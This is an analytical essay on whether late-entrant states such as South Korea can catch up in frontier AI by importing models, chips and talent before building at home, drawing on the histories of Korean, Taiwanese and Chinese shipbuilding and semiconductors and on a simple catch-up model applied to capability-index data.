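# Can late-entrant states catch up in frontier AI by importing first and building at home later?

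## The path and the three standards for judging it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best-known ones come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and governments elsewhere want to know whether their own countries could make one. On June 20, 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited Korean teams to compete to build a national AI model. The goal was at least 95 percent of the performance of global models released in the previous six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*.

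By October 2026 the government had conceded that the AI landscape had changed dramatically, particularly since Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model that spring. It kept the competition going and announced a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in state funding, due to start in March 2027. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, notes that the original project also aimed to build a frontier model, "but today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

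Korea was also a late entrant in industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors. In *All In*, an essay for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), Hyejin Kim and Erik Mobrand describe its method as learning to mimic a sector's leading firms and then outperforming them. They think Korea may have the technical skill to do this again in AI, but they doubt it can raise enough money.

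A late entrant is a state, such as Korea, whose developers began building large AI models after the leaders had established themselves. China is the early case and Korea a later one. On the import-then-indigenize path, a country first acquires foreign designs, equipment and know-how, then learns to produce and improve the product without them. China's government included a very similar approach in its 2006 national science plan, which called for "co-innovation and re-innovation based on the assimilation of imported technologies," as translated in McGregor (2011), *China's Drive for 'Indigenous Innovation'*. The drafters also warned that a country which imports technology without absorbing it will weaken its own research. Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the skills and organisation that let a firm or country use knowledge from outside.

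The imports were often mundane. In 1978 Samsung paid a Japanese electronics company a fixed $800,000 under a ten-year contract for colour television technology. It is one of 8,346 contracts between Korean and foreign firms, signed from 1970 to 1993, that the economists Choi and Shim (2024) collected from government archives for *From Adoption to Innovation*. Nearly all covered know-how, such as blueprints, technical services and training. In the growth model that Choi and Shim fitted to the data, Korean firms' own innovation accounts for 8 percent of productivity growth in 1973 and 74 percent in 2023, and technology adopted from abroad accounts for the rest. Those shares depend on the model's assumptions, but they give a fair idea of what a completed switch from importing to home-grown improvement looks like.

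### What goes into a large model

The imports available to an AI developer depend on how AI systems are made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In the first, developers collect text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from.

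The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections in response to its mistakes. These strengths are called weights, and a finished set of weights is, for practical purposes, the model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These chips, and machine time on them, are called compute.

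The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Developers train it further on selected examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. The reward method works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Post-training takes less compute than pretraining but far more human labour. Since the start of 2025, more of the improvement in models has come from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, than from making them bigger. The same report estimates that assembling the data, staff and compute to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

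A country that has never trained a model still needs chips to run someone else's for users, and models that reason at length before answering need more of them.

The stages leave out the largest expense, which is the research needed to decide what to do in each one. Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, less than a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute over a year, 22.6 percent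 of it on final runs. Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12.3 percent of it on final runs.

This matters for a late entrant because, if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who already knows what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this. A company that copies should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Without its video models, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent, though that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide. The saving is plausible, but nobody has measured its size.

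Developers with little compute can also try to come up with better ideas than the leaders. Scarcity pushes them towards risky ideas that save compute, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek has produced several. But according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, large labs keep an advantage because testing whether an idea still works at scale takes a lot of compute.

### Four ways to import

A country can import most of these inputs in some form. Developers can gather data from the public internet or buy it, and Korea has earmarked 800 billion won for buying it. The hardest input to import is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as a sense of which experiment to run next. Most of the other inputs come through four channels.

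A late entrant can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and so benefit from someone else's pretraining. It can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one; some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. It can bring home researchers with tacit knowledge from working for the leaders. And it can buy chips, or rent time on chips in another country.

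Korea's competition uses some of these channels but rules out another. The ministry offered to match what each team spends on recruiting outstanding researchers from abroad, up to 2 billion won a year, and to supply chips, starting with 500 per team. But the entrants must train their models from scratch at home, as IVA notes, so no team can download a foreign model and build on it. The new frontier programme relies even more heavily on bought hardware. The government expects 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won to pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

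Training a model at home therefore does not make a country independent at every layer of the technology. *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that Samsung makes phones, displays, memory and processors but still depends on Arm's chip architecture and Google's Android. A developer can likewise build its model at home while relying on foreign chips, so models and chips need to be assessed separately.

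### Using, following, leading

Whether a late entrant has caught up depends on what it is trying to do. Three standards are worth keeping apart.

Using means that a country's firms and agencies can run and adapt a strong model under their own control. Control is harder to get than access, because anyone with a subscription can send questions to a model in an American data centre, but the provider or its government can end the arrangement. In 2026 the US government restricted exports of Mythos. The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* credits that decision with drawing other governments' attention to the need for models of their own. CSIS also describes a temporary suspension that year of allied countries' access to Anthropic's most capable models. Open weights stored on a domestic machine avoid this risk because the developer cannot recall them,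 but they become outdated, and their owner depends on someone else to release a better model.

This standard is enough for many purposes. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in a September 2026 post that not all the AI that industry needs has to be a massive frontier model, and that cost, speed, security and specialisation also matter. Bae warned in the same post that countries without frontier AI could fall much further behind those that have it (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The two statements are compatible, because a model that falls short of a national research programme's goals may still serve a hospital well.

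Following means training models at home at a steady lag, measured as the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. Korea's original target was of this kind. The ministry tied it to models from the previous six months, so every strong release abroad raised it, and a team could improve a great deal in a year and still miss it. In August 2026 the best Korean entry scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, while the leading models scored 61 to 63. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that, by the government's account, a team needed more than 57 to meet the goal.

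The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected the ministry's explanation that circumstances had changed. "U.S. and Chinese AI were already continuing to advance back then," Han wrote. The criticism is fair, because a plan to follow other countries has to include a forecast of how fast they will move.

Leading means matching or passing the best models in the world, and the import channels have a limit here that more effort cannot remove. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself go beyond what already exists. Choi and Shim assume the same limit in their account of Korean manufacturing, where adopting a foreign firm's technology can never make the buyer more productive than the seller, but the buyer's own innovation has no such limit. Korean firms that overtook the foreign firms they had learned from did so with their own research, though imports may have brought them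 to the point where that research could succeed.

The same country can therefore have caught up by one standard and not by another in the same year. Suppose a state buys enough chips, downloads the strongest open model and adapts it to its own language and laws. It meets the standard for using, perhaps within months, since advanced open models trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It doesn't yet meet the standard for following, because it hasn't trained a model of its own, and its engineers may learn little from adapting someone else's. China's planners described this danger in 2006. Another state might train respectable models every year but remain a year behind the frontier, and so meet the standard for following but not for leading.

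Even a country that follows successfully may also struggle to get its model adopted. A professor of technology management at Korea University told Lee that once a frontier-level Korean model exists, companies and public institutions will probably choose it over the national foundation model. Free foreign models also compete with any home-built model that trails them. The case for following then depends on benefits other than the model itself, such as trained people or insurance against a cut-off.

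Governments do not always say which standard they mean. Korea calls its new programme a frontier project, and vice minister Ryu Je-myung described the choice as between a "mid-tier model" and one able to compete with the world's best. But the programme's stated aim is to compete with leading Chinese open models, which trail the frontier, so reaching it would make Korea a good follower.

The distinction matters for export controls, the limits that governments place on selling technology abroad, which work by narrowing one or more of the four channels. Controls that arrive after a late entrant has started will accomplish little if it needs imports only to get started, but a cut-off could hold it further back if it needs new chips and new models to learn from every year. Choi and Shim simulated a foreign ban on technology transfer to Korea and found that it lowered Korea's welfare by 6.7 percent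 and raised the foreign country's by 4.6 percent. The foreign country gained at first from weaker competition, but lost later as its export market shrank and it had less to learn from Korea. Their ban works because a foreign company has to agree to each sale, but a late entrant needs no seller's agreement to use a model that anyone can download.

The number of developers at the frontier also matters. People who hope for agreements on how fast or how safely to build the most powerful systems generally find a few parties easier to work with than many. The number of parties depends on how many states can lead, or follow closely enough to take over if a leader slows down. Misuse requires much less capability, because anyone who downloads an open model can switch off external safeguards such as content filters. Even a state or criminal group that could never have trained a strong model can already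 misuse one.

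## How Korea, Taiwan and China built their own ships and chips

How far the history of ships and chips applies to AI depends on who sold the technology, on what terms, and what the buyers went through before they benefited from it.

### Hyundai's first shipyard

Korea's shipbuilding output grew from 15,000 gross tons in 1972 to more than 10 million by 2000, according to Sungsoo Song's *Growth and Technological Development of the Korean Shipbuilding Industry*. Most of the early growth came from Hyundai, a construction group whose founder, Chung Ju-yung, decided in the late 1960s to build oil tankers.

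Chung first looked for a partner in Japan, but Mitsubishi wanted sole management rights and a cap of 50,000 tons on the yard's capacity. A team of Japanese government experts had also reported that large-scale shipbuilding in Korea would not be viable, and Japan's shipbuilders' association refused joint ventures on that basis. Chung then walked away from an Israeli and Norwegian partnership because the partners insisted on running the yard. From then on he sought foreign loans and know-how, but not a foreign owner.

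He found both in Europe. Japanese yards feared that teaching a Korean company would create a competitor, while Europe's shipbuilders were already in decline and, as Song explains, more willing to sell their knowledge. The German yard A. G. Weser asked for $5.8 million plus 5 percent of the price of each ship. A&P Appledore, a British consultancy so new that it had no technical office, agreed in September 1971 to $1.7 million plus 0.5 percent. It brought in Scott Lithgow, a Scottish shipbuilder, to supply training and the drawings for a tanker that could carry about 260,000 tons.

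The money was harder to get. Barclays agreed to lend but wanted a guarantee from Britain's export credit agency, and the agency wanted proof that a reputable shipowner would buy from a yard that did not yet exist. In April 1972 George Livanos, a Greek shipowner looking for cheap tankers, ordered two for a reported $62 million. If Hyundai delivered late, it would have to return his instalments with interest. Barclays then signed a loan of £18.4 million. Banks in France, Spain, West Germany and Sweden also lent, largely so that Hyundai could buy equipment from their own countries, such as two 450-ton gantry cranes from West Germany. According to AMRO (2026), a regional economic research office, the Korean state helped with cheap credit, tax holidays and guarantees of foreign loans. The first phase of the yard cost about $129 million, nearly four times the total assets of Hyundai's construction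 company.

HD Hyundai Heavy Industries' *Our Heritage* says Chung won over Appledore's chairman by showing him a banknote with a Korean warship on it. The banknote may have helped, but the British guarantee depended on the Livanos order.

Hyundai planned to send 54 managers and foremen to Scott Lithgow for six months of training. The contract let them copy anything connected with the ship under construction, so they bought the largest photocopier they could find and copied everything, including planning documents and shop-floor instructions. The copies were only partly useful, because shipbuilding drawings rely heavily on the reader's experience and these used imperial units, while the Koreans worked in metric. *International Transfer of Tacit Knowledge* (2020), a study of the episode based on archives and interviews, concludes that the skills reached Korea mainly through the foreign managers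 Hyundai hired and the employees it sent abroad. The yard's first president was a Dane, Kurt Schou, who brought four Danish engineers with him.

Hyundai built the yard and its first two tankers at the same time and finished the yard in two years and three months. The front and back halves of the first tanker did not fit together. Workers carried out 104 on-site experiments before completing the two ships. Hyundai's inspection pass rate rose from 38.1 percent in 1973 to 84.1 percent in 1976. The rush also endangered workers. In 1973 alone, 34 died in accidents at the yard, which ran sixteen-hour days and had no independent union.

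Then the oil shock of 1973–74 wiped out the demand for tankers. Livanos took the first ship late and refused the second, and a Hong Kong owner refused two more. Hyundai set up its own shipping company to run the three unwanted tankers, and filled the yard with cargo ships for Kuwait and Nigeria.

Korean shipbuilders took much longer to learn design than construction. For five years Hyundai imported every design drawing. It opened a design office in 1978, bought more design technology from Germany, Denmark and Canada, and in 1984 built its own tank for testing model hulls, work it had previously paid foreign laboratories to do. Hyundai was already the world's largest shipbuilder by then, with 10.3 percent of global orders in 1983, but a survey based on 1992 figures still rated Korean design at 71 against 100 for Japan. Korean yards later dominated the market for ships that carry liquefied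 natural gas, but they still pay a French company, GTT, for the design of the tank linings.

### Samsung's memory chips

Korea had hosted foreign chip factories for almost twenty years before it had a serious chip company. Fairchild and Motorola opened assembly plants there in the mid-1960s to use cheap labour. The plants imported their materials and machines, exported their product, and had almost no links with local firms. In 1983 Korea was still mainly an assembly site, so hosting the plants had taught it little about making advanced chips.

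Samsung changed this by buying the technology itself. On March 15, 1983, it announced that it would enter the market for advanced memory chips and finish its first production line within a year, according to Okuyama's *半導体の歴史* ("History of Semiconductors"). The product was the 64K DRAM, a chip that holds about 64,000 bits of a computer's working memory. Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, had spent the previous year consulting experts in the United States, Japan and Korea. He insisted on a site within an hour of Seoul because he thought top engineers would not move to the provinces.

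The design came from Micron, then a small American company, and the manufacturing process from Sharp in Japan. Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, writes in *The Roles of Government in Development Detours* (2024) that designs for the next generation, 256K, were expensive and hard to buy, so Samsung developed its own. Lee adds that some foreign companies offered to sell Samsung a design for the 1-megabit chip only after it had succeeded with the 256K. *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned online history of the industry, places Samsung's 256K chip in the same family as the Micron design, so Samsung may have relied on Micron's work more than Lee's account suggests.

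Samsung and its rivals also hired engineers who had worked for American chip companies, many of them Koreans returning home. To measure what such engineers brought, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, searched patent records for people who had filed semiconductor patents in the United States and later in Korea or Taiwan. After removing false matches, they found 28 engineers, who filed 82 patents after moving. Those patents drew on the work of the engineers' former American employers, citing it more often than a control group of similar patents did. The sample is tiny and leaves out engineers who moved without patenting, but interviews the researchers conducted in both countries support the finding. Neither Korea nor Taiwan received any American semiconductor patents in 1983. In 1997 Korea received 386 and Taiwan 267, compared with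 155 for Germany.

Samsung's chip business lost heavily in its early years. The price of a 64K chip fell from $3.50 to $0.35 by 1985. According to *FAB / VOL. II*, the business's losses exceeded $300 million by the end of 1986, more than its equity, and the rest of the Samsung group covered them. Texas Instruments sued for patent infringement the same year. An American trade body banned Samsung's exports to the United States, and Samsung settled with a licensing agreement worth more than $1 billion. A trade agreement between Washington and Tokyo helped by keeping Japanese prices up, which let Korean producers undercut them. Samsung's memory business made its first profit in 1988.

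By then Samsung had nearly caught up. The same online history puts its lag at about three years for the 256K chip in 1984, two years for the 1-megabit chip in 1986 and one year for the 4-megabit chip in 1988. It caught up in 1990 and produced the first 64-megabit chip in 1992, nine years after the announcement. The government got involved late, starting a joint research programme in 1986, when the next chips had become too expensive and risky for one firm. By 1998 Korea had 41 percent of the world market for DRAM.

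This success was largely limited to memory chips, however. In 1993 they made up about 85 percent of Korea's chip production but only 27.5 percent of world chip demand, and Korea still imported most of the other chips it used, including microprocessors.

### Taiwan's public laboratory

In Taiwan, the state bought the technology. In March 1976 ITRI, a public research institute founded in 1973, signed a contract with the American electronics company RCA for a complete chip-making process, for roughly $3.5 million. RCA was losing interest in chips, and the process was already old, but ITRI mainly wanted to train people. About forty engineers went to RCA's American plants, and a pilot factory opened in Taiwan in October 1977. Within months it was producing a higher share of working chips than RCA's own lines.

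ITRI then moved the technology and some of its staff into companies. UMC, founded in 1980, made simple chips for products such as watches and telephones. TSMC followed in 1987 under Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before coming to Taiwan to run ITRI. Chang proposed a factory that would make only chips designed by other companies. Private investors were wary, so the government put up about 48 percent of the capital. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, took 27.5 percent and contributed its manufacturing technology and patent licences.

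TSMC began about two generations behind the leaders. Because it designed no chips, it could put all its effort into manufacturing, and foreign customers who could take their orders elsewhere told it what they needed next. In 2018 it passed Intel by mass-producing 7-nanometre chips (the number is a generation label, and smaller means newer) while Intel was struggling with its equivalent. Taiwan took 42 years from the RCA contract to reach this point, compared with nine years for Samsung in memory chips.

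In 1990 and 1991, ITRI led a consortium that designed a common architecture for laptop computers, which small Taiwanese firms then mass-produced. *The Roles of Government in Development Detours* treats this as a turning point because several of ITRI's earlier projects had failed.

### China's shipyards

Chinese yards started importing technology soon after the country opened to foreign trade in the late 1970s, beginning with licences for European ship engines. In the 1990s Kawasaki, which had also trained Hyundai's staff, set up a joint yard with a Chinese shipping company. According to the figures Song reproduces, China's share of world orders rose from 5.2 percent in 1997 to 36.0 percent in 2007, while Japan's fell from 37.9 to 11.5 percent.

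From 2006 China's central government backed shipbuilding as a strategic industry, and local governments handed out cheap land and credit. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated what this support cost and what it achieved. China does not publish the subsidies, so they had to infer them. They modelled how shipyards around the world decide to open, close, expand and take orders, then calculated how much support would explain how Chinese yards behaved after 2006.

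China gave its shipbuilders an estimated $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, most of it to help new yards open. The support made China's share of the world market more than 40 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and about 70 percent of that gain came at the expense of yards in other countries. For every dollar of subsidy, Chinese shipbuilders earned about 18 cents in additional lifetime profit. Subsidies for opening new yards wasted the most money because they drew in small, inefficient firms, many of which stood idle once the boom ended.

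These figures depend on how well the model separates subsidies from real gains in efficiency. If they are even roughly right, the policy was a poor investment, but it achieved the government's goal of making China the world's largest shipbuilder. A state that wants an industry for security may accept such a return, so forecasts that assume governments will stop spending when they lose money could be wrong.

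### China's unfinished case in chips

The Chinese state has also spent heavily on chips. Its main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The results vary widely between products, mostly because of one machine.

Chip makers print circuits with light. The most advanced machines for this use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, therefore has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. It still produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. Taiwan's TSMC had reached that generation five years earlier, and by 2023 it was two generations further on.

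Flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, went differently. Its makers increase capacity by stacking layers, which does not require EUV. The Chinese company YMTC, founded in 2016, could buy the machines it needed, and by 2022 it was selling chips with about as many layers as the leading firms' chips. Then the United States restricted its access to equipment. The same state backed both products, and both drew on the same pool of engineers, so the comparison is good evidence that the supply of machines explains much of the difference.

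China is now trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to mass production. If the Chinese team gets there in much less time, it will be the strongest case yet of a late entrant building a machine that nobody would sell it.

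### From imitation to a different path

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, writing about nineteenth-century Europe in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), argued that countries that industrialise late can grow faster than the pioneers did because they can install the best available machinery without having paid to develop it. To do so, they need an institution that can raise a great deal of capital at once, as the large banks did in Germany and the state did in Russia. Korea's state-controlled banks and family conglomerates fit this pattern well.

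Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) explains what firms have to do with the machinery once they have it. Kim studied Korean companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, and found that they first duplicated foreign products, then made improved imitations, and finally innovated. Moving up required existing knowledge and intense effort, and managers often deliberately created a crisis to produce that effort. Hyundai created one by promising Livanos two tankers from a yard it had not yet built, and Samsung created one with its one-year deadline.

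Jee and Hötte (2025), in *From catch-up to frontier*, found some statistical evidence that imitation feeds later innovation. Korea offers a lesser kind of patent, the utility model, for small improvements and adaptations. Jee and Hötte used Korean applicants' US patents as a measure of frontier technology. Later inventors cited these patents more often when the patents built on earlier Korean utility models. Some firms may simply be better at both kinds of invention, so the link does not prove that the small improvements caused the large ones.

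Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim argued in 2001 that imitation cannot be the whole story. As Keun Lee (2019), in *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging*, sets out their scheme, a late entrant can choose among three strategies:

- Path-following means adopting an older generation of technology. It is cheap, and sellers hardly mind parting with it, but the buyer can compete only at the low end of the market.
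- Stage-skipping means going straight to the current generation. A newcomer with low wages and the latest equipment is dangerous to the established firms, so they may refuse to sell.
- Path-creating means betting on the next generation before the leaders do. Nobody has a head start, but the technology is still unreliable and may turn out to be the wrong one.

The steelmaker POSCO used the first two in turn. It began with mature Japanese technology, then bought state-of-the-art plant cheaply during the global steel recession of the 1980s, and in the late 1990s it outperformed Nippon Steel, which had taught it. Digital television is the best-known example of path-creating. Japanese firms had invested heavily in analogue high-definition television. After an American company demonstrated a digital version in 1990, a Korean consortium of firms and public laboratories switched to digital. Nobody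 knew which technical standard would win, so the consortium assigned different companies to different candidates. Lee, Lim and Song (2005) add in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging* that the Koreans could do this because they already made analogue sets and had paid for access to foreign research.

Keun Lee calls the underlying problem the catch-up paradox: "you cannot catch up if you just keep catching-up." Copying yields less as the follower gets closer, and the leaders become less willing to sell and quicker to sue. Overtaking therefore needs a window of opportunity, a period when the barriers to entry fall. A new generation of technology can open a window because the leaders have money tied up in the previous generation. A slump can also open one, because equipment is cheap and established firms are cautious, and a government can open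 one by changing the rules to favour newcomers.

Lee also advises late entrants to choose fields with a short technology cycle, such as electronics, over fields with a long one, such as pharmaceuticals. When knowledge goes out of date quickly, the leaders' accumulated stock of it is worth less. Gerschenkron, by contrast, argued that late entrants benefit from waiting until a technology has matured.

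AI has a very short cycle by this measure, so the theory seems to favour late entrants. But Lee was doubtful even before the current boom. He wrote that advanced economies had started most of the new wave of technologies, including AI, and already had a head start. A window opens for late entrants when the leaders cling to old methods, but the leading AI companies have so far replaced their own.

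### Five conditions, and some failures

Most of this theory comes from studies of firms that succeeded, so traits these firms shared can easily be mistaken for causes of their success. The cases above point to five conditions, but the evidence for each changes when failures are included.

Shipbuilders and chipmakers in these countries needed foreign firms willing to license technology to them. The sellers were mostly firms with little to lose, such as Scott Lithgow, a shrinking Scottish shipyard, an American conglomerate that was leaving the chip business, and a small chip designer that could use the money. The strongest incumbents refused or attached conditions, as Mitsubishi did. These sales may have hastened the sellers' decline, though Scott Lithgow was in trouble long before its deal with Hyundai. An AI developer that builds on open weights does not need a willing seller.

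Being able to buy machines mattered just as much. Hyundai, POSCO, Samsung and TSMC all bought equipment from the same suppliers as their competitors, often on credit. None of them had to make its own cranes or lithography machines, and TSMC still doesn't. China's logic chipmakers, by contrast, can't buy some of the machines they need because the suppliers' governments block the sales.

Late entrants have more time to learn when a product changes slowly or predictably. An oil tanker of 1974 was much like one of 1971. Memory chips changed quickly but predictably, with each generation holding four times as much as the last, so Samsung's engineers knew years ahead what they would have to build. China's Project 908 failed to keep pace. The government launched it in 1990 to build a chip factory in Wuxi that was modern by the standards of the time, using state money, machines and a licensed American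 process. Approvals, negotiations and construction took most of the decade, and the process was several generations out of date when production began.

Korean and Taiwanese producers were under pressure to perform because they sold abroad, to customers who could go elsewhere. Livanos could refuse a late tanker, and American chip designers could leave TSMC. Lee (2024), in *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea*, regards domestically owned exporters as the core of the Korean model, since multinationals tend to leave when wages rise. Brazilian shipbuilders lacked this pressure. In the 1970s Brazil had one of the largest shipbuilding order books in the world, yards set up by Dutch and Japanese firms, and generous state credit. But most of the orders came from Brazilian owners who had little choice of supplier, and costs stayed far above those in Asia. The industry collapsed when the state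 ran short of money in the 1980s.

Finally, someone had to cover the losses in bad years. The Samsung group carried its chip business through the losses of the mid-1980s. In 1989 the Korean government suspended debt repayments for Daewoo's shipyard and gave it new loans, while banning new entrants and new capacity across the industry until 1993. But covering losses without imposing discipline leads to shipyards more like Brazil's, or like the idle ones that Chinese subsidies paid for.

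An attempt usually fails without these five conditions, but meeting all five does not guarantee success. Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor opened in 1987, the same year as TSMC, and came to do the same kind of contract manufacturing. It had licensed technology, imported machines, foreign customers and the backing of a wealthy state. It lost money for much of the 2000s, and in 2009 Singapore's state investment company sold it to investors from Abu Dhabi. The contract chip business had room for only a few firms at the leading edge, and TSMC reached the necessary scale first. For a country entering AI now, as Korea is, Chartered may be a closer comparison than TSMC.

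### Does complexity defeat copying?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that starting late is not an advantage, at least in advanced weapons. They say military technology has become so complex since the late nineteenth century that copying it now requires much of the industrial and scientific base that produced it. More of the knowledge is also held in the routines of large organisations, so neither a spy nor a single defector can collect it.

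Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapon. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had its first comparable ship in service by 1909. China had a much harder time matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite its huge economy, access to a great deal of foreign technology and, by many accounts, stolen design data. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, with engines that Gilli and Gilli considered inadequate.

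The ship and chip cases are compatible with this argument. Nobody would license a stealth fighter to China or sell it the machine tools for the engines, and no foreign customer could return a defective one, so three of the five conditions were missing. The difficulty may therefore have come as much from the lack of sellers as from complexity. Samsung and TSMC mastered some of the most complicated manufacturing in the world with help from willing suppliers. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers with Chinese engines, which suggests that complexity delays but does not stop a determined state with a large industrial base. On the other hand, EUV lithography supports Gilli and Gilli's view. Chinese engineers understand the principles and have plenty of money, yet they have not matched a machine that ASML first sold in quantity in the late 2010s.

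AI differs from the fighter and the lithography machine because copied model weights work on any suitable computer, whereas stolen engine drawings are useless to a country that cannot cast the turbine blades. Gilli and Gilli's argument is therefore weak when a late entrant only wants to use a strong model. It is much stronger when the entrant wants to build the next one, which depends on the experience of large teams and on infrastructure that does not come with the weights.

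## Following a moving frontier: the arithmetic and the measured lag

A country that builds its own AI models has to chase competitors who keep improving. Economists have had a simple model of such a chase since 1966, when Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They compared T, the best technology known anywhere, with A, the technology that people in one country actually use. T improves at a constant percentage rate. A improves in proportion to its distance from T, because a country that is further behind has more to copy:

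dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

Here Φ is the speed of adoption, which rises with h, people's level of schooling. Nelson and Phelps had farmers in mind, since the better-educated ones took up new methods sooner.

In the long run, A grows as fast as T but stays a fixed percentage below it. More schooling shrinks this gap and faster progress at the frontier widens it, but no amount of schooling lets a country that only copies catch up.

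Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel added a term for the country's own innovation in 1994. They later allowed for the possibility that copying is harder for a country that is very far behind. In that version, a country with too little skill falls further behind every year instead of settling at a stable distance from the frontier.

### A worked illustration

The same reasoning applies to an AI capability index, using points instead of percentages. The example below is an illustration, not a model fitted to data.

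Suppose the frontier gains g points a year. The follower gains r points from its own research, which is what it would achieve with nobody to copy. It also gains k times the gap, where k is the copying rate. The gap therefore changes by g − r − k × gap each year, and it stops changing when

gap = (g − r) / k

Two of these quantities have been measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had gained about 6 points a year. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed model, whose developer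 keeps the weights private.

If the follower does no useful research of its own, r is 0 and the copying rate k must be 14 / 8, or 1.75. That rate is fast enough that the follower would close more than four-fifths of the gap within a year if the leaders stopped work. The lag in time is 8 / 14 of a year, or just under seven months.

For a pure copier, the lag in years is 1 / k, however fast the leaders move. If they doubled their pace, the copier would end up 16 points behind instead of 8, but the lag would still be seven months. Better copying shortens the lag but never removes it. To overtake the leaders, the follower needs r to be greater than g, meaning its own research must move faster than the leaders do. Once it is ahead, there is nothing left to copy and the formula no longer applies.

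Very different followers can be 8 points behind the frontier. The table shows three, with the frontier gaining 14 points a year.

| Follower's own research (points a year) | Copying rate that produces an 8-point gap | Gap one year after all copying stops | Eventual lag if the leaders double their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 22 points | 7 months |
| 7 | 0.875 | 15 points | 10 months |
| 12 | 0.25 | 10 points | 27 months |

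The pure copier loses most if it is cut off, and the strong researcher loses most if the frontier accelerates. An observer can't tell the three apart from the gap or from their growth rates, since all three gain 14 points a year once the gap is stable. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to individual companies and found that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14.3. This doesn't show that Moonshot's own research is nearly as productive as OpenAI's, because a company that only copied would have the same slope.

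The formula also leaves out what leaders can learn from the follower, especially when the follower publishes its models. It doesn't account for changes in the copying rate either, which can occur when leaders hide more of their methods or copying tools improve. Still, under the formula, copying alone would produce a stable lag, so a lag that shrinks towards zero and then reverses would be evidence of something more than copying.

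### Why eight points can mean seven months or four

Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag directly for January 1 to May 28, 2026, and got four months, not seven. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date, rather than points divided by a trend.

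This method shortens the lag partly by defining a tie generously. The researchers rebuilt the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and they counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the rebuilds. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

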